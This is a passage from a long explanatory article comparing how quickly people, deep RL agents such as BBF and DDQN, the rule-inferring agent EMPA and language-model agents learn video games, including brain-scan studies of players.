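BBF is a descendant of DQN, and its main advantage is that it learns more from each experience. DQN updates its network once every four steps, while BBF makes eight updates per step, or 32 times as many. A network trained this heavily on little experience tends to overfit to its earliest games, so BBF partly resets its network every 40,000 updates and retrains it on the stored experience. BBF's network is also much larger, and it is trained to predict its own future internal representations, which lets it learn even when no reward arrives.

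Replaying old experience can inflate a network's value estimates. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, observed this feedback loop in the game *Alien*. When an action earns a reward r, the network raises its estimate for that action and also for the same action on the next, similar-looking screen. The Q-learning target includes that second estimate, so the next replay raises the original value again. In the worst case, the value climbs towards r/(1 − γ), which is 100 for a single reward of 1 when γ is 0.99.

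*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced an agent that learns to predict the next state and reward, then uses these predictions to compare possible sequences of actions before it moves. The agent's average score on Atari 100k was 2.4 times the human tester's, and its median was 1.3 times. The average is less impressive than it sounds because two games, *Breakout* and *Demon Attack*, account for about two-fifths of it.

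Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observations to Events*, took agents that learn predictive models, including Simulus from 2025, and trained them to predict which parts of the screen would change as well as what it would look like. Scores rose by 10% to 45% on several benchmarks, including Atari 100k. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, averaged the value estimates of five BBF networks. With two updates per step, the combination scored 0.96 on the middle-half measure, where 1 is the tester's level, and a single BBF scored 0.84. One larger network with about as many parameters as the five together scored 0.72.

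The table shows results after 100,000 steps, including the two games that Atari 100k shares with the 2017 study.

| Player | Games above the tester's score, out of 26 | *Frostbite* | *Amidar* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0 | 65 | 6 |
| BBF (eight updates per step) | 12 | 2,385 | 245 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 15 | 1,136 | 185 |
| Five BBF networks (two updates per step) | 10 | 1,955 | 292 |
| Professional tester | – | 4,335 | 1,720 |

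In *Frostbite*, people who had read the manual averaged 1,848 in their first game, more than EfficientZero V2 scored after nearly two hours and close to the score of the five combined networks. Training runs vary widely on this game, so the agents' ranking is uncertain, but they all score well below the tester. People in the 2017 study reached the tester's level without a manual within 15 minutes, at least in their best games.

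*Amidar* remains difficult even with much more practice. *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) gives scores after 10 million frames, or 46 hours of play, the same amount as in the earliest DDQN comparison. DQN scored 178 points and the paper's own agent scored 595, about a third of the tester's score. Newer agents don't always learn faster. The agent in *NASDAQ* (2026) scored 158 on *Amidar* after 100,000 steps, less than BBF had scored three years earlier.

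Years of work on the same 26 games could also have produced agents that suit those games in particular. Schwarzer and colleagues checked this by running BBF on 29 other Atari games. Both BBF and DQN did worse there, but BBF kept its advantage.

The test leaves out games that demand advanced exploration, such as *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Venture*, but a few of its 26 games still have rewards that are hard to find. In *Private Eye*, a detective game, the tester scored 69,571, while BBF scored 41 and EfficientZero V2 scored 100. EfficientZero V2 also averaged zero in *Freeway*, where a player scores no points until the chicken has crossed the whole road.

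## A model with human-like assumptions built in

Hiding cues from people shows which ones they rely on, but not whether the expectations behind those cues are enough to explain how fast people learn. Tsividis and colleagues instead built a set of human-like expectations into an agent and compared its learning with people's on 90 simple games. They called the agent EMPA (Exploring, Modeling and Planning Agent) and the general method theory-based reinforcement learning. A theory here is an explicit set of rules for a game, which the agent infers from play and then uses to plan.

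On most of the games, EMPA learned about as efficiently as people, while DDQN was more than a hundred times less efficient. This is good evidence that the right expectations can produce human-like learning speed, but weaker evidence about how people learn that fast, because EMPA also received information that the human players had to find out themselves.

### Ninety games made of coloured blocks

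The 300 players each tried six games in random order, so each game had 20 players. The researchers started with 27 games, 17 of them from a competition for general game-playing programs, and then made variants by changing the objects, their movements or the conditions for winning. Each game has four to six levels with the same rules but different layouts. In *Bait*, for example, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key, which unlocks the exit.

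Players got much the same instructions as in the researchers' earlier Atari study, and also learned that each game had several levels. They could restart a level, or give up on a game if they made no progress for several minutes. They earned $3.50 plus a bonus of up to $1.

Each object appeared as a plain block whose colour varied from player to player, so neither semantic cues nor a habit such as avoiding red things could help on average. Players could still see which blocks were distinct objects, and all objects of one kind had the same colour. These games are therefore closer to the plain-block version of Dubey and colleagues' platform game than to the version with every object cue hidden.

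### A language for simple games

EMPA describes each game in the Video Game Description Language, or VGDL, which Schaul introduced in 2013. A VGDL game is a short program with three main parts:

1. Object types specify how each kind of thing moves. Some things stay put, some move at random, some travel in a straight line, and some chase or avoid another kind of object. One type is the avatar, the figure the player controls.
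2. Contact rules specify what happens when two kinds of things touch. EMPA considers 14 possible effects, such as destroying, teleporting, transforming or picking something up. A rule can have a condition, such as that the player must be carrying a key.
3. Termination conditions specify when the player wins or loses. EMPA considers only conditions in which the number of some kind of object reaches zero.

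In *Frogs*, a version of the road-crossing game *Frogger*, trucks destroy the avatar on contact and logs carry it along. Touching the goal flag removes it, and the player wins when no flags are left and loses when no avatar is left. Crossing the river on a log is harder to express because the avatar touches the log and the water at once, so the VGDL program keeps a hidden count called "safety". Logs add to it, water subtracts from it, and water kills the avatar when the count is too low.

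Most of EMPA's expectations come from what this language can and can't express. In the language, things affect each other only on contact, which is also part of infants' core knowledge of objects. Objects of one kind all behave alike, which is a strict form of the similarity prior. The chasers and avoiders are a simple form of the agency prior. EMPA has no semantic priors, so it treats a key as just a kind of block until it touches one.

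A few games don't quite fit EMPA's built-in assumptions. In *Jaws*, for example, the player can win by surviving for 500 steps, but EMPA cannot represent a time limit. It can still win because its planner avoids anything it predicts will lead to a loss.

### Scoring the possible rules

With ten kinds of object, EMPA's version of VGDL allows more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ different games. A player who could rule out half of the remaining games with each observation would need only about 125 observations to find the right one.

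EMPA compares rule sets using Bayes' rule and gives every rule set the same prior probability. Its expectations therefore come only from which rule sets it considers. People probably don't start with equal probabilities, since Pouncy and Gershman found that players expect some kinds of rule more than others.

With equal priors, what matters is how well each rule set predicts what the agent has seen. EMPA splits that prediction into three factors for each step and multiplies them over the whole game. If θ is a complete set of rules, s the sequence of game states so far and a the agent's actions, then

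p(θ | s, a) ∝ p(first state) × the product over all steps of [p(win, loss or neither) × p(contact events) × p(free movements)]

Suppose a block moves one square to the right three times in a row. If it always moves right, the probability of this is 1. If at each step it is equally likely to stay still, move up, move down, move left or move right, the probability is (1/5)³, or 1 in 125. If these are the only two possibilities and they start out equally likely, the probability that the block always moves right is now 99.2%.

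Contacts are even more informative, because EMPA assumes that the same contact always has the same effect. At each step, EMPA multiplies a rule set's likelihood by 1 − ε if the rule set explains every contact event and all the events it predicted occurred, and by a small number ε otherwise. If ε were 0.01, a single collision would make a correct rule set 99 times as probable as an incorrect one.

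EMPA avoids listing every rule set by tracking the possible movements of each object type separately and keeping only the most probable contact rules. When an event contradicts a contact rule, EMPA treats the rule as missing a condition and adds the simplest one that fits.

### Exploring and planning

EMPA can learn how objects move by watching, but it has to act to find out what they do on contact. It therefore tries to cause every kind of contact it has not yet seen, including contact between two other objects. Once it learns that it can remove a kind of object, it also tries to remove all of them, in case that wins the game. This builds the object prior into EMPA as an exploration rule, which Davidson and Lake's agent lacked.

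EMPA plans by searching through moves simulated under the most probable rules. If collecting every diamond wins the game under those rules, each diamond is a subgoal. The planner gives a simulated state a value of 100 divided by the number of diamonds left, so collecting one of three raises the value from 33 to 50. A smaller term raises the value as the avatar gets closer to a diamond. With three diamonds left, each square between the avatar and the nearest diamond lowers the value by about 0.11.

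The search also discards an imagined state unless it contains something new, such as an object in a square that object has not yet occupied. In its long-term mode, EMPA examines up to 1,000 imagined states before giving up, and doubles the limit after repeated failures. It plans again if its avatar ends up somewhere unexpected, or if something dangerous nearby moves in a way EMPA did not predict.

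### From first contact to a win

In *Zelda*, the player has to pick up a key and take it to a door while avoiding dangerous creatures, which are spiders in the game's original graphics. EMPA starts by standing still for 15 steps and watching the creatures. At first it can predict only that they will move at random, but after several steps it has a better model of their movements.

The agent then plans a path to each kind of object and follows the first path it finds. After several dozen steps, it has learned that walls block its way and that spiders are dangerous. It has not yet learned what the key and the door do, so it plans routes to both that avoid the spiders.

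After a few hundred steps, EMPA has picked up the key. Because carrying something might change the effect of any contact, the results of its earlier tests may no longer hold. The key might let the avatar walk through walls or survive a spider. After about another hundred steps, EMPA has touched everything with and without the key and found that only the door behaves differently. Touching the door with the key wins the level.

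On the next level, EMPA can plan a route straight to the key and then the door, even though the layout is new. It may make a detour if it sees a new kind of creature, such as a bat or a scorpion.

When semantics were masked, the players in Dubey and colleagues' study had little reason to return to the door. EMPA returns because its designers built in the assumption that carrying an object can change what other objects do. This assumption is more abstract than knowing what keys are for, but it solves the same problem.

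### How the study measures efficiency

Tsividis and colleagues combine how far a player gets with how quickly:

efficiency = (levels completed ÷ levels in the game) × (levels completed ÷ steps to completion)

A player who completes all five levels of a game in 500 steps scores 1 × 5/500, or 0.01, while one who completes four in the same number of steps scores 0.8 × 4/500, or 0.0064. Missing one level lowers the score by 36% because the formula multiplies the fraction of levels completed by the number completed per step.

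The meaning of "steps to completion" is less clear for a player who never finishes. In *Zelda*, DDQN won four levels after 100,000 steps but did not complete the fifth within its limit of a million. If the count stops at the last win, DDQN's efficiency is 0.8 × 4/100,000, or 0.000032, about 310 times lower than that of a player who finished in 500 steps. If the count includes all million steps, it is about 3,100 times lower.

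The researchers don't give an explicit rule for this, saying only that the measure summarises performance over a given range of steps, which could fit either reading. The choice matters much more for DDQN, which often got stuck, than for the comparison between EMPA and people. It could move some games from one published category to another, although DDQN's result on *Zelda* is less than a hundredth of the human one under either reading.

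A step also means something different for people. Their games kept running when they pressed nothing, whereas the agents' games waited for each action. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers counted actions instead of game time. Pausing to watch would therefore add nothing to a person's count, while EMPA's waiting turns are actions and presumably do count. But EMPA never had to hurry, and it had up to 24 hours of computing time for each game. The study measures how much experience each player needed and provides little information about how long they took to think.

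### EMPA, people and deep RL agents

EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games. It did better than people on about two-thirds of the games and worse on about a third. A factor of ten is a generous margin, since an agent could need 1,000 steps for something people finish in 100 and still fall within it.

EMPA also failed at some games. In one, none of its ten runs got past the first level. In *Sokoban*, a puzzle about pushing boxes into holes, and in one version of a digging game, it completed a level in fewer than three runs out of ten.

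DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, more than 1,000 times on 45, and more than 10,000 times on 22. Rainbow, which learns Atari games much faster than DDQN, did no better here on average. The researchers partly blame the long random phase at the start of both agents' training, but when they reduced DDQN's random actions to 10% over 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 steps, the slowest schedule worked best.

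DDQN won the first level of *Bait* as quickly as people, but took 250,000 steps to win the first two levels. In *Butterflies*, where the player catches insects before they reach their cocoons, it won four levels in as few as 20,000 steps, then failed the fifth because the obstacles were arranged slightly differently. These are largely failures to reuse what it had learned, since the rules stay the same from level to level.

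DDQN spent most of its time bumping into neutral objects such as walls, and typically touched deadly objects hundreds or thousands of times before it learned to avoid them. People and EMPA touched deadly objects only a few times. Both went more or less directly to unfamiliar objects, and later mostly to the ones they needed.

This makes it more likely that people and EMPA learn in similar ways, because two learners could get the same score while behaving quite differently. But people sometimes overlooked a useful action that was always on EMPA's list. EMPA also often kept looking for new ways to win after finding one, whereas people seemed to expect a game to have a single goal. Adding that expectation to EMPA would probably make it faster and more human-like.

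### Rules without good exploration or planning

To see which parts of EMPA mattered, the researchers removed some of them. In one set of tests, they replaced its search for new contacts with random actions, which became less frequent over the first 1,000 or 2,000 steps. The agent could still infer rules from what it happened to see and plan towards any win it knew of. But this version failed completely in many more games, particularly those where the player has to do several things in sequence before the first win.

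Removing parts of the planner had similar effects. Without any one of subgoals, the reward for getting closer, or the rule for discarding familiar states, EMPA failed to win even one level of some games. Removing several of these at once made EMPA perform worse still, and the most heavily reduced versions failed about as often as DDQN.

Expectations about the form of the rules were therefore not enough on their own. An agent can have exactly the right set of possible rules and still learn nothing about a door it never reaches. But the tests don't neatly separate task discovery from execution, because EMPA uses the same planner to explore and to win. An agent that can't plan a route to the key won't find out what the key does, no matter how much it favors exploration.

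None of these tests changed the language of the rules or the agent's input. They show that EMPA needed exploration and planning, given everything else it had, but they can't show how much of its success came from VGDL.

### What the researchers told EMPA

The table compares what each kind of player started with.

| | People | EMPA | DDQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| View of the game | Coloured blocks | A list of objects, their positions and contact events | An image of 64 × 64 pixels |
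| Which figure it controls | Had to find out | Given | Had to learn |
| Which objects are walls | Had to find out | Given, but not what walls do | Had to learn |
| Possible rules | Their own expectations | A subset of VGDL | None stated |
| Time to think | Game kept running | Game waited | Game waited |

EMPA's input describes events as well as objects, so the agent has less to interpret than a human player does. When the avatar picks up a key, the agent receives a description of the event, including which objects touched and what happened to them. A person sees one block disappear next to another and has to work out whether it was collected, destroyed or moved elsewhere.

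The researchers also told EMPA which object was its avatar, how the avatar could act, and what it fired, if anything. They argue that the agent could have worked all this out using the same kind of inference, but with more computation. They did not test this, but it is plausible because a player needs only a few key presses to find their own figure among identical squares.

The most serious objection is that EMPA searches for rules in VGDL, the same language the researchers used to write the games, so something close to the true rules was nearly always among the possibilities. A person playing a new game has no such guarantee. Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether the approach would work as well in environments that match the agent's assumptions less closely.

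The planner also includes some knowledge of games. For example, it treats picking up anything the avatar can carry as progress, which is useful in a game with a key. The researchers say such rules help when the search is limited but aren't strictly necessary.

People had advantages too. They could apply what they learned in their first game to the next five, while EMPA started each game afresh. They had also grown up with objects, goals and, in most cases, video games.

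Some of the difference between EMPA and DDQN could also come from their input, because EMPA received objects and DDQN received pixels. Davidson and Lake's results suggest that this isn't the main explanation, because object maps did not speed up their agent's early learning. Giving DDQN EMPA's list of objects and events would have been a better test.

EMPA shows that a particular combination of expectations, exploration and planning is enough for human-like efficiency in games of this kind, if the agent can already recognise objects and events. It doesn't show that people represent games in anything like VGDL. Researchers still use EMPA as a baseline, for example in *Reason to Play* (2026), which compares several kinds of agent with people's play and brain activity.

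### Agents that write their own rules

VGDL limits EMPA to games whose rules mostly concern contact between two objects. Later researchers replaced VGDL with Python and used large language models to write the rules. A Python program can describe almost any game, but there are far too many possible programs to score one by one. The language model proposes likely ones, so its training replaces much of the constraint that VGDL placed on the search in EMPA.

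Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, used GPT-4 in this way. WorldCoder's program has to reproduce everything the agent has observed so far. It must also be optimistic, meaning that at least one plan would lead to a reward if the program were correct. If the agent tries that plan and gets no reward, the program is wrong and GPT-4 revises it. The agent therefore has a plan to try even before its first reward.

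WorldCoder needed about 50 actions to write a usable model of *Sokoban*, one of the games EMPA handled badly, while deep RL agents needed millions of steps to solve basic levels. As Tang and colleagues point out, the language model WorldCoder uses was almost certainly trained on text about the game, which dates from 1982. That training was not enough to play well, since a language model that chose each move directly solved only about 15% of basic levels.

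The optimism rule made little difference in *Sokoban*, where rewards are frequent. It mattered more in a set of grid games with keys and doors, where the agent received its goal in words, such as "open the door". When the agent had to learn each game separately, it could solve the harder ones only with the rule. WorldCoder works from a symbolic description of each state, as EMPA does, and assumes that nothing happens by chance.

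### TheoryCoder and hand-written concepts

*Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents TheoryCoder, a more direct successor to EMPA. TheoryCoder plans at two levels. The upper level works with abstract actions, such as "push a box into a hole", and the lower level uses a Python model of the game to find the key presses for each one. GPT-4o writes the Python model from up to ten random actions and a text description of the game.

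TheoryCoder solved all nine levels of *Sokoban* and a variant of *Push Boulders*, two games the researchers chose because EMPA had done poorly on them. GPT-4o wrote a correct model of each game on its first try. The rules of both games are simple, so EMPA probably struggled with planning. The abstract actions made planning much easier for TheoryCoder, cutting its planning time on one *Sokoban* level from 150 seconds to 0.4.

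However, the researchers wrote those abstract actions by hand, and the actions contain useful advice. The one for *Sokoban* specifies that no other box may end up stuck, which most players learn by trapping a box in a corner.

For comparison, the researchers also asked o1, an early reasoning model, to plan moves by itself. In the word puzzle *Baba Is You*, where players change the rules by pushing words around, o1 failed 5 of 13 levels. It still failed 4 when given the correct rules and the abstract plan for each level, so most of its difficulty there was in carrying out the task rather than discovering what to do. Newer models are much stronger, but the comparison is still a good way to separate these two abilities.

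In *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (Ahmed, Irie and colleagues, 2026), the language model also writes the abstract actions. This version, TheoryCoder-2, receives the goal in words and a few toy examples of abstract actions, such as "eat". It learned to pick up objects in one game and to unlock doors in another, then combined the two skills in three larger levels. It solved two of the three, and no other agent in the comparison solved both. It used about 33,000 tokens (the units in which language models process text) on the unlocking game and about 2,000 or 2,500 on each larger level.

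Across all 13 tasks, TheoryCoder-2 used about 122,000 tokens, compared with 438,000 for WorldCoder and 157,000 for o4-mini, a small reasoning model that planned its moves directly. Both TheoryCoder papers describe this kind of lower usage as sample efficiency, but they count language model calls or tokens rather than experience in the game, so these results can't be compared directly with EMPA's.

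TheoryCoder-2 is also sensitive to how its input describes the game. When the state listed "open door" and "closed door" as separate objects, the agent wrongly inferred that open doors disappear. The agent worked reliably after the researchers described a door as one object that could be open or closed.

### Hundreds of small programs

Atari games are harder to describe in code because movement is finer and some events are unpredictable. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, therefore asked a language model to write hundreds of small programs for each game, every one covering a single regularity. One might predict that the player dies on touching a skull, and another that pressing left moves the player two pixels to the left. The system combines their predictions by multiplication:

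p(next state | history) ∝ p₁^θ₁ × p₂^θ₂ × p₃^θ₃ × …

Each p is one program's prediction, and θ here is the weight the system gives that program after checking it against past play. Suppose one program gives a 90% chance that the player moves left and a 10% chance that the player stays put, and has a weight of 1. A second program, about walls, gives 10% and 90% and has a weight of 2. The products are 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.009 for moving and 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.081 for staying. Dividing each by their sum gives a 90% chance that the player stays put. The system drops programs whose weights fall too low.

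PoE-World started with a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames that earned no reward in *Montezuma's Revenge*, then practised for at most 3,000 steps. It reached the first key, worth 100 points, in both the original game and a rearranged version with more ladders and enemies. PPO scored zero in both after 20 million steps. In *Pong*, PoE-World lost by about 12 points, while PPO lost by 21 after 100,000 steps and won by 17 after 20 million.

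The model of *Montezuma's Revenge* had more than 4,000 lines but predicted the next state exactly in only 31% of random test frames. The planner still reached the key in five of nine attempts. WorldCoder's model of the same game had fewer than 100 lines, and it wrongly let the player fly and included bullets that aren't in the game.

PoE-World does not learn what earns reward or decide what to explore. Its object detector also needed manual corrections for each game, which is why Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested it on only two. PoE-World solves a harder modelling problem than EMPA, but it leaves out much of the task discovery that made EMPA's results interesting.

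### Program-writing agents in games without stated goals

More recent agents do have to discover the goal. They play ARC-AGI-3, the set of abstract puzzle games that Liu and colleagues used to record people thinking aloud. Its main score compares the number of actions an agent needs with the number people need.

*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that writes a Python model of each game, checks it against every move so far, simplifies it, and plans with it before acting. With GPT-5.5, the agent completed 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58%. With the older GPT-5.4, it completed eight and scored 41%, so the results depend on the language model's abilities as well as on the method. The results also varied between runs, and the study did not test the agent's parts separately.

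Writing a program may not be worth the effort for a simple game. *Tycho* (2026) therefore lets the agent decide when to build or use a model, whereas EMPA always works from its rules.

*Schema* (2026) tests more clearly what the programs contribute. The same language models scored 34 to 41 percentage points higher with this system than with ordinary coding tools, which already let them keep notes and run code. In one puzzle, the player moves shapes and mirrors until the reflections match a target. When the researchers removed the planner, the agent's program still reproduced all 252 moves recorded before the level began, so it had already captured the rules at work in those moves. But the agent had to work out its routes by hand, and it took 233 actions to finish the level, compared with 65 with the planner.

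## Brain scans and spoken thoughts during play

Suppose two people each take 100 steps to win a level. One realises after 20 steps that an orange block works as a key, and spends the other 80 fetching it and taking it to a door. The other picks up the block by accident while wandering and happens to walk into the door. Only the first could explain how to win, but their finishing times don't show this, and their moves may not either. Liu and colleagues point out that a player who keeps pushing the same object could be testing an idea, carrying out a solution or acting on a false belief.

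Having both people play the level again would help show who understood it, since that person should now be much faster. Researchers have also scanned people's brains while they learn new games, and asked players to say what they are thinking.

### Learning games in a scanner

Tomov, Tsividis and colleagues (2023), in *The neural architecture of theory-based reinforcement learning*, used functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, to scan 32 people as they learned VGDL games. Each person played six games of nine levels, with one minute per level. A level restarted after every win or loss, and when the minute ran out the next level began, even if the player hadn't solved the last one. Later levels added new objects and rules so that players always had something left to learn. The objects were coloured squares with abstract symbols, and the researchers told players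 that the symbols only showed which objects were of the same kind.

Researchers need to know when learning happened to find it in a brain scan, so Tomov and colleagues used EMPA as a model of the player. They ran it on the record of each person's game and noted when it revised its theory of the rules. They then looked for brain areas whose activity varied with the content of the theory, and for areas that responded when the theory changed.

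Activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, varied with the theory's content. Revisions to the theory coincided with activity there and in two visual areas further back, the occipital cortex and the fusiform gyrus. The brain's representation of the theory also briefly strengthened at each revision. Tomov and colleagues suggest that prefrontal areas send expectations to visual areas, where mismatches with what is on the screen trigger a correction. In their analysis of how the areas influence one another, information seemed to flow from front to back during revisions, which fits this explanation.

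A finishing time can't show anything so specific. But this analysis uses the moments when EMPA learned, and people may learn later than EMPA does. When Liu and colleagues recorded people playing a different set of games, players first showed that they understood a rule an average of 91 actions after it first took effect. Some of that delay is probably because players didn't mention the rule as soon as they understood it. The direction of flow is also uncertain, because it is a statistical estimate from scans taken two seconds apart, and signals pass between brain areas much faster than that.

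Tomov and colleagues also found that EMPA's theory matched the brain better than the internal activity of a trained DDQN did. However, *Reason to Play*, which uses the same scans, identified seven errors in the DDQN's code. For example, the agent chose between only two of its six actions when it explored, and reloading a saved agent left its main network with random weights. The researchers corrected the code, trained a new DDQN and still found that EMPA's theory was the better match in 19 of 23 brain areas.

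The direction of the original result therefore holds up, though 19 out of 23 is less decisive than it sounds because activity in different parts of one brain tends to rise and fall together. Neither agent predicted brain activity well. The correlation between predicted and measured activity was below 0.01 for both, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match.

### Steps to the first win and to later wins

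*Reason to Play* compares people's play with that of DDQN, EfficientZero V2, EMPA and eight reasoning models, five from the Qwen3.5 family and three from DeepSeek. Reasoning models are large language models trained to write out their reasoning before they answer or act. At each step, each reasoning model received a text listing the colour and position of every object, the score and whatever the player was carrying. It also had access to the whole game so far, including its own earlier reasoning.

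The paper measures discovery as the number of steps up to and including the first win on a level, counting failed attempts. Execution is the number of steps in each later win on the same level. A player who loses after 40 steps, wins after another 60 and then wins again in 30 has a discovery time of 100 and an execution time of 30. Agents had to win twice in a row before moving on, and the researchers trimmed the human records to fit the same rule.

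The researchers compared an agent's discovery times with people's using the earth mover's distance between the logarithms of the two sets of times. If the sets are the same size, this means sorting each from fastest to slowest, pairing the times in order and averaging the absolute differences between their logarithms. Suppose people take 50, 100 and 200 steps on three levels and an agent takes 100, 200 and 400. Every pair differs by a factor of two, so the distance is the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.69. The distance would also be 0.69 if the agent were twice as fast as people.

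| Player | Discovery distance from people | Median steps per later win | Execution distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 32 | – |
| Eight reasoning models | 0.28 to 0.65 | 45 to 88 | 0.39 to 0.96 |
| EMPA | 0.49 | 34 | 0.29 |
| DDQN | 3.07 | 189 | 2.05 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 3.22 | 40 | 0.42 |

The published execution figures suggest that the researchers used natural logarithms. If so, DDQN's discovery times typically differ from people's by a factor of about 22, EMPA's by 1.6, and those of DeepSeek V4-Pro, the closest reasoning model, by 1.3. Seven of the eight reasoning models came closer to people than EMPA did.

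The gap between EfficientZero and people includes the agent's practice on three easier levels that the researchers designed for each game. Not counting that practice, its median time to a first win was between 31 and 408 steps, depending on the game, which was close to people's on several games. Most of its experience evidently went into learning the basics. The deep RL agents' step counts exclude the tuning runs, in which the researchers tried 256 configurations of each agent on every game.

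The measure pools all levels, so a small distance doesn't mean that the same levels are hard for an agent and for people. If people need 50 steps for one level and 200 for another, an agent that needs 200 for the first and 50 for the second still gets a distance of zero. The paper's results for individual games show the same broad pattern, with a good deal of variation.

The discovery times also cover only levels that the player won. DeepSeek V4-Pro had the most human-like times but solved at most 55% of its levels, so its distance of 0.28 is based on fewer than 60 first wins. If a model wins easy levels at a human pace and never wins the hard ones, its failures don't increase its distance. Slow human discoveries are missing too, because people had only a minute per level. The distance is good evidence that reasoning models and people need similar amounts of experience when they succeed,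 and that DDQN needs far more.

### Replaying the winning route

People's median time to a first win ranged from 46 to 124 steps across the seven games, with an average of 73. Their later wins took a median of 32 steps. Very roughly, then, more than half of the steps before a first win went into finding out what to do and recovering from mistakes. This estimate is inexact because people also get better at the moves with practice and may still be learning rules after they win.

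The reasoning models saved fewer steps on later attempts. On average, their first wins took between 61 and 121 steps, depending on the model, and their later wins took medians of 45 to 88. Their written reasoning shows that they saved less because they often repeated the same moves after a win, even when they had already described a shorter route. For example, in a game where the player needs a key to open a door, a model that had gone to the door, then to the key and then back to the door would take the same route again. Some smaller models repeated their moves even when the other characters were in different places.

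*Reason to Play* presents this as a general difference between reasoning models and people, but its detailed results show that the habit is weaker in the larger Qwen models and almost absent in the DeepSeek ones. A model that understood the level might still repeat its route, because the models had to win twice in a row to advance, and on a level without random events, repeating a route that works is the safest way to do that. Penalizing extra steps would show whether the models could shorten the route when they had a reason to.

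EfficientZero showed the opposite pattern. It was very slow at discovery but then executed almost as efficiently as people. DDQN was slow at both. Counting only total steps would hide this difference between the two deep RL agents.

### Counting solved levels

People solved 75% of all the levels they played, EMPA solved 64% and DDQN solved 28%. The reasoning models solved between 11% (the smallest Qwen model) and 65% (DeepSeek V3.2). These models date from May 2026 or earlier, so newer ones would probably do better.

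The same paper has a table in which the smallest Qwen model solves 50% of levels and DeepSeek V3.2 solves 87%, more than people. The table probably counts only the levels a model reached, which would explain the high figures. By this count, a model that wins the first level of a nine-level game and gets stuck on the second scores 50%, but it would score about 11% if the levels it never reached counted as failures.

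Neither count is entirely fair. The table favours models that get stuck early, because the hardest levels are then left out. The lower figures penalise those models heavily, because people moved on after a minute and could still win an easier level later, while a stuck model could not. People failed to win in about 24% of their attempts at a level, from 7% in *Zelda* to 46% in *Chase*, where the player has to catch fleeing birds in the right order.

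In a separate test, the researchers switched off the models' reasoning and left only past observations and actions in the text. DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 65% to 18%, and the largest Qwen model from 55% to 19%. This suggests that the models work out much of what they need during the game, because they should have lost less if they had simply recognised each game from their training data.

### How much the prompt told the models

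The researchers wrote three versions of the opening instructions. The minimal prompt lists the available actions and the answer format. The elaborate prompt adds a general description of how grid games work and hints about discovering rules. The full-rule prompt also gives the rules of the game.

Comparing play under all three prompts would measure task discovery quite directly. A model that knows the rules only has to carry out the task, so the extra steps it takes under the minimal prompt would be the steps needed to find the rules. The elaborate prompt would show how far general advice reduces that number. But *Reason to Play* compares the prompts only for predicting brain activity. All its main results on play, including the distance of 0.28, come from the elaborate prompt.

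The hints may only make up for what people know from other games, or they may also point the models towards things that a player would otherwise have to think of. There is no way to tell without the comparison. The models could also have prior knowledge of these particular games, since the complete rules are public online and the researchers could not check the training data.

In one published example, DeepSeek V3.2 played a *Zelda* game with the minimal prompt, which gave no hints about which object it controlled or how to win. It began by writing about 12,000 characters, mostly about which of the listed objects it controlled, if any. It then pressed up, saw that the dark blue object had moved up one square, and concluded that this was the player. It won the level on about the 33rd step and then worked out that it had probably won by carrying the orange object to the green one.

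The example also shows a weakness in the disguise. The researchers had replaced names such as "key" with the names of colours. Later in the game, the model died when it touched an object called GOLD, and its output included a remark that gold might have been treasure. A yellowish square would suggest treasure to a person much less strongly than the word "gold" does.

### Predicting brain activity

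For the brain comparison, the researchers didn't have the models play. They gave each model a text description of what a person in the scanner had seen up to a given moment, and recorded the activity inside its network just before it would have answered. They used two-thirds of the levels to fit a formula that predicts brain signals from this activity, and tested it on the rest. They also separated out the part of the brain signals they could predict from key presses, the passing of time or which game the person was playing.

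In the visual areas, the predictions of the best reasoning models correlated with the measured signal at about 0.07 to 0.10. EfficientZero, the best of the other models, stayed below 0.015. These correlations explain at most about 1% of the variation in the signal, since the share explained is the correlation squared. Brain scans are noisy, and studies of people listening to stories report similarly low correlations.

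Researchers usually estimate how much of the brain signal is predictable at all by showing people the same thing twice. That doesn't work here, because each person plays the game differently. On the first level of *Bait*, half of the 21 players in one group had made a unique sequence of moves by the fourth step.

Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Brain Alignment of Reasoning and Action Representations from Vision-Language and Action Models*, reanalysed the same 32 people's scans using models that see images of the game. Averaged over the whole brain, the correlation was 0.029 for vision-language models with no prompt, 0.013 for EMPA and 0.005 for DDQN. The analysis used little information from the two older agents, only eight signals from EMPA, such as its surprise at the next state, and how often DDQN chose each action. But the newer models still did better when Oota and colleagues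 reduced their activity to eight numbers as well.

The controls in *Reason to Play* suggest that these results are not strong evidence that language models and people learn games in the same way. Giving a model the full rules made little difference to how well it predicted brain activity, which suggests that the match didn't depend on having information about the rules. Cutting the model's record of the game to a tenth of its length reduced the match only slightly, so a long record wasn't essential either.

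DeepSeek V4-Pro, the best player, had the most human-like discovery times, but a mid-sized Qwen model best predicted activity in every group of brain areas. Oota and colleagues also found that a reasoning model's activity tended to match brain activity less well while the model was writing out its reasoning than when it gave its action.

The models and the brain are therefore alike mostly in how they represent the current scene. Trained Qwen models predicted brain activity more than six times as well as untrained copies with the same design, so training matters. The deep RL agents did about as well as the untrained copies. The low score for EMPA's theory is harder to interpret, because the vectors that represent the theory leave out how EMPA explores and plans.

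*Reason to Play* acknowledges that its brain measure doesn't capture learning or planning, but its abstract describes reasoning models as compelling accounts of human learning and decision making. The evidence for that claim has to come from how the models play.

### Players who think aloud

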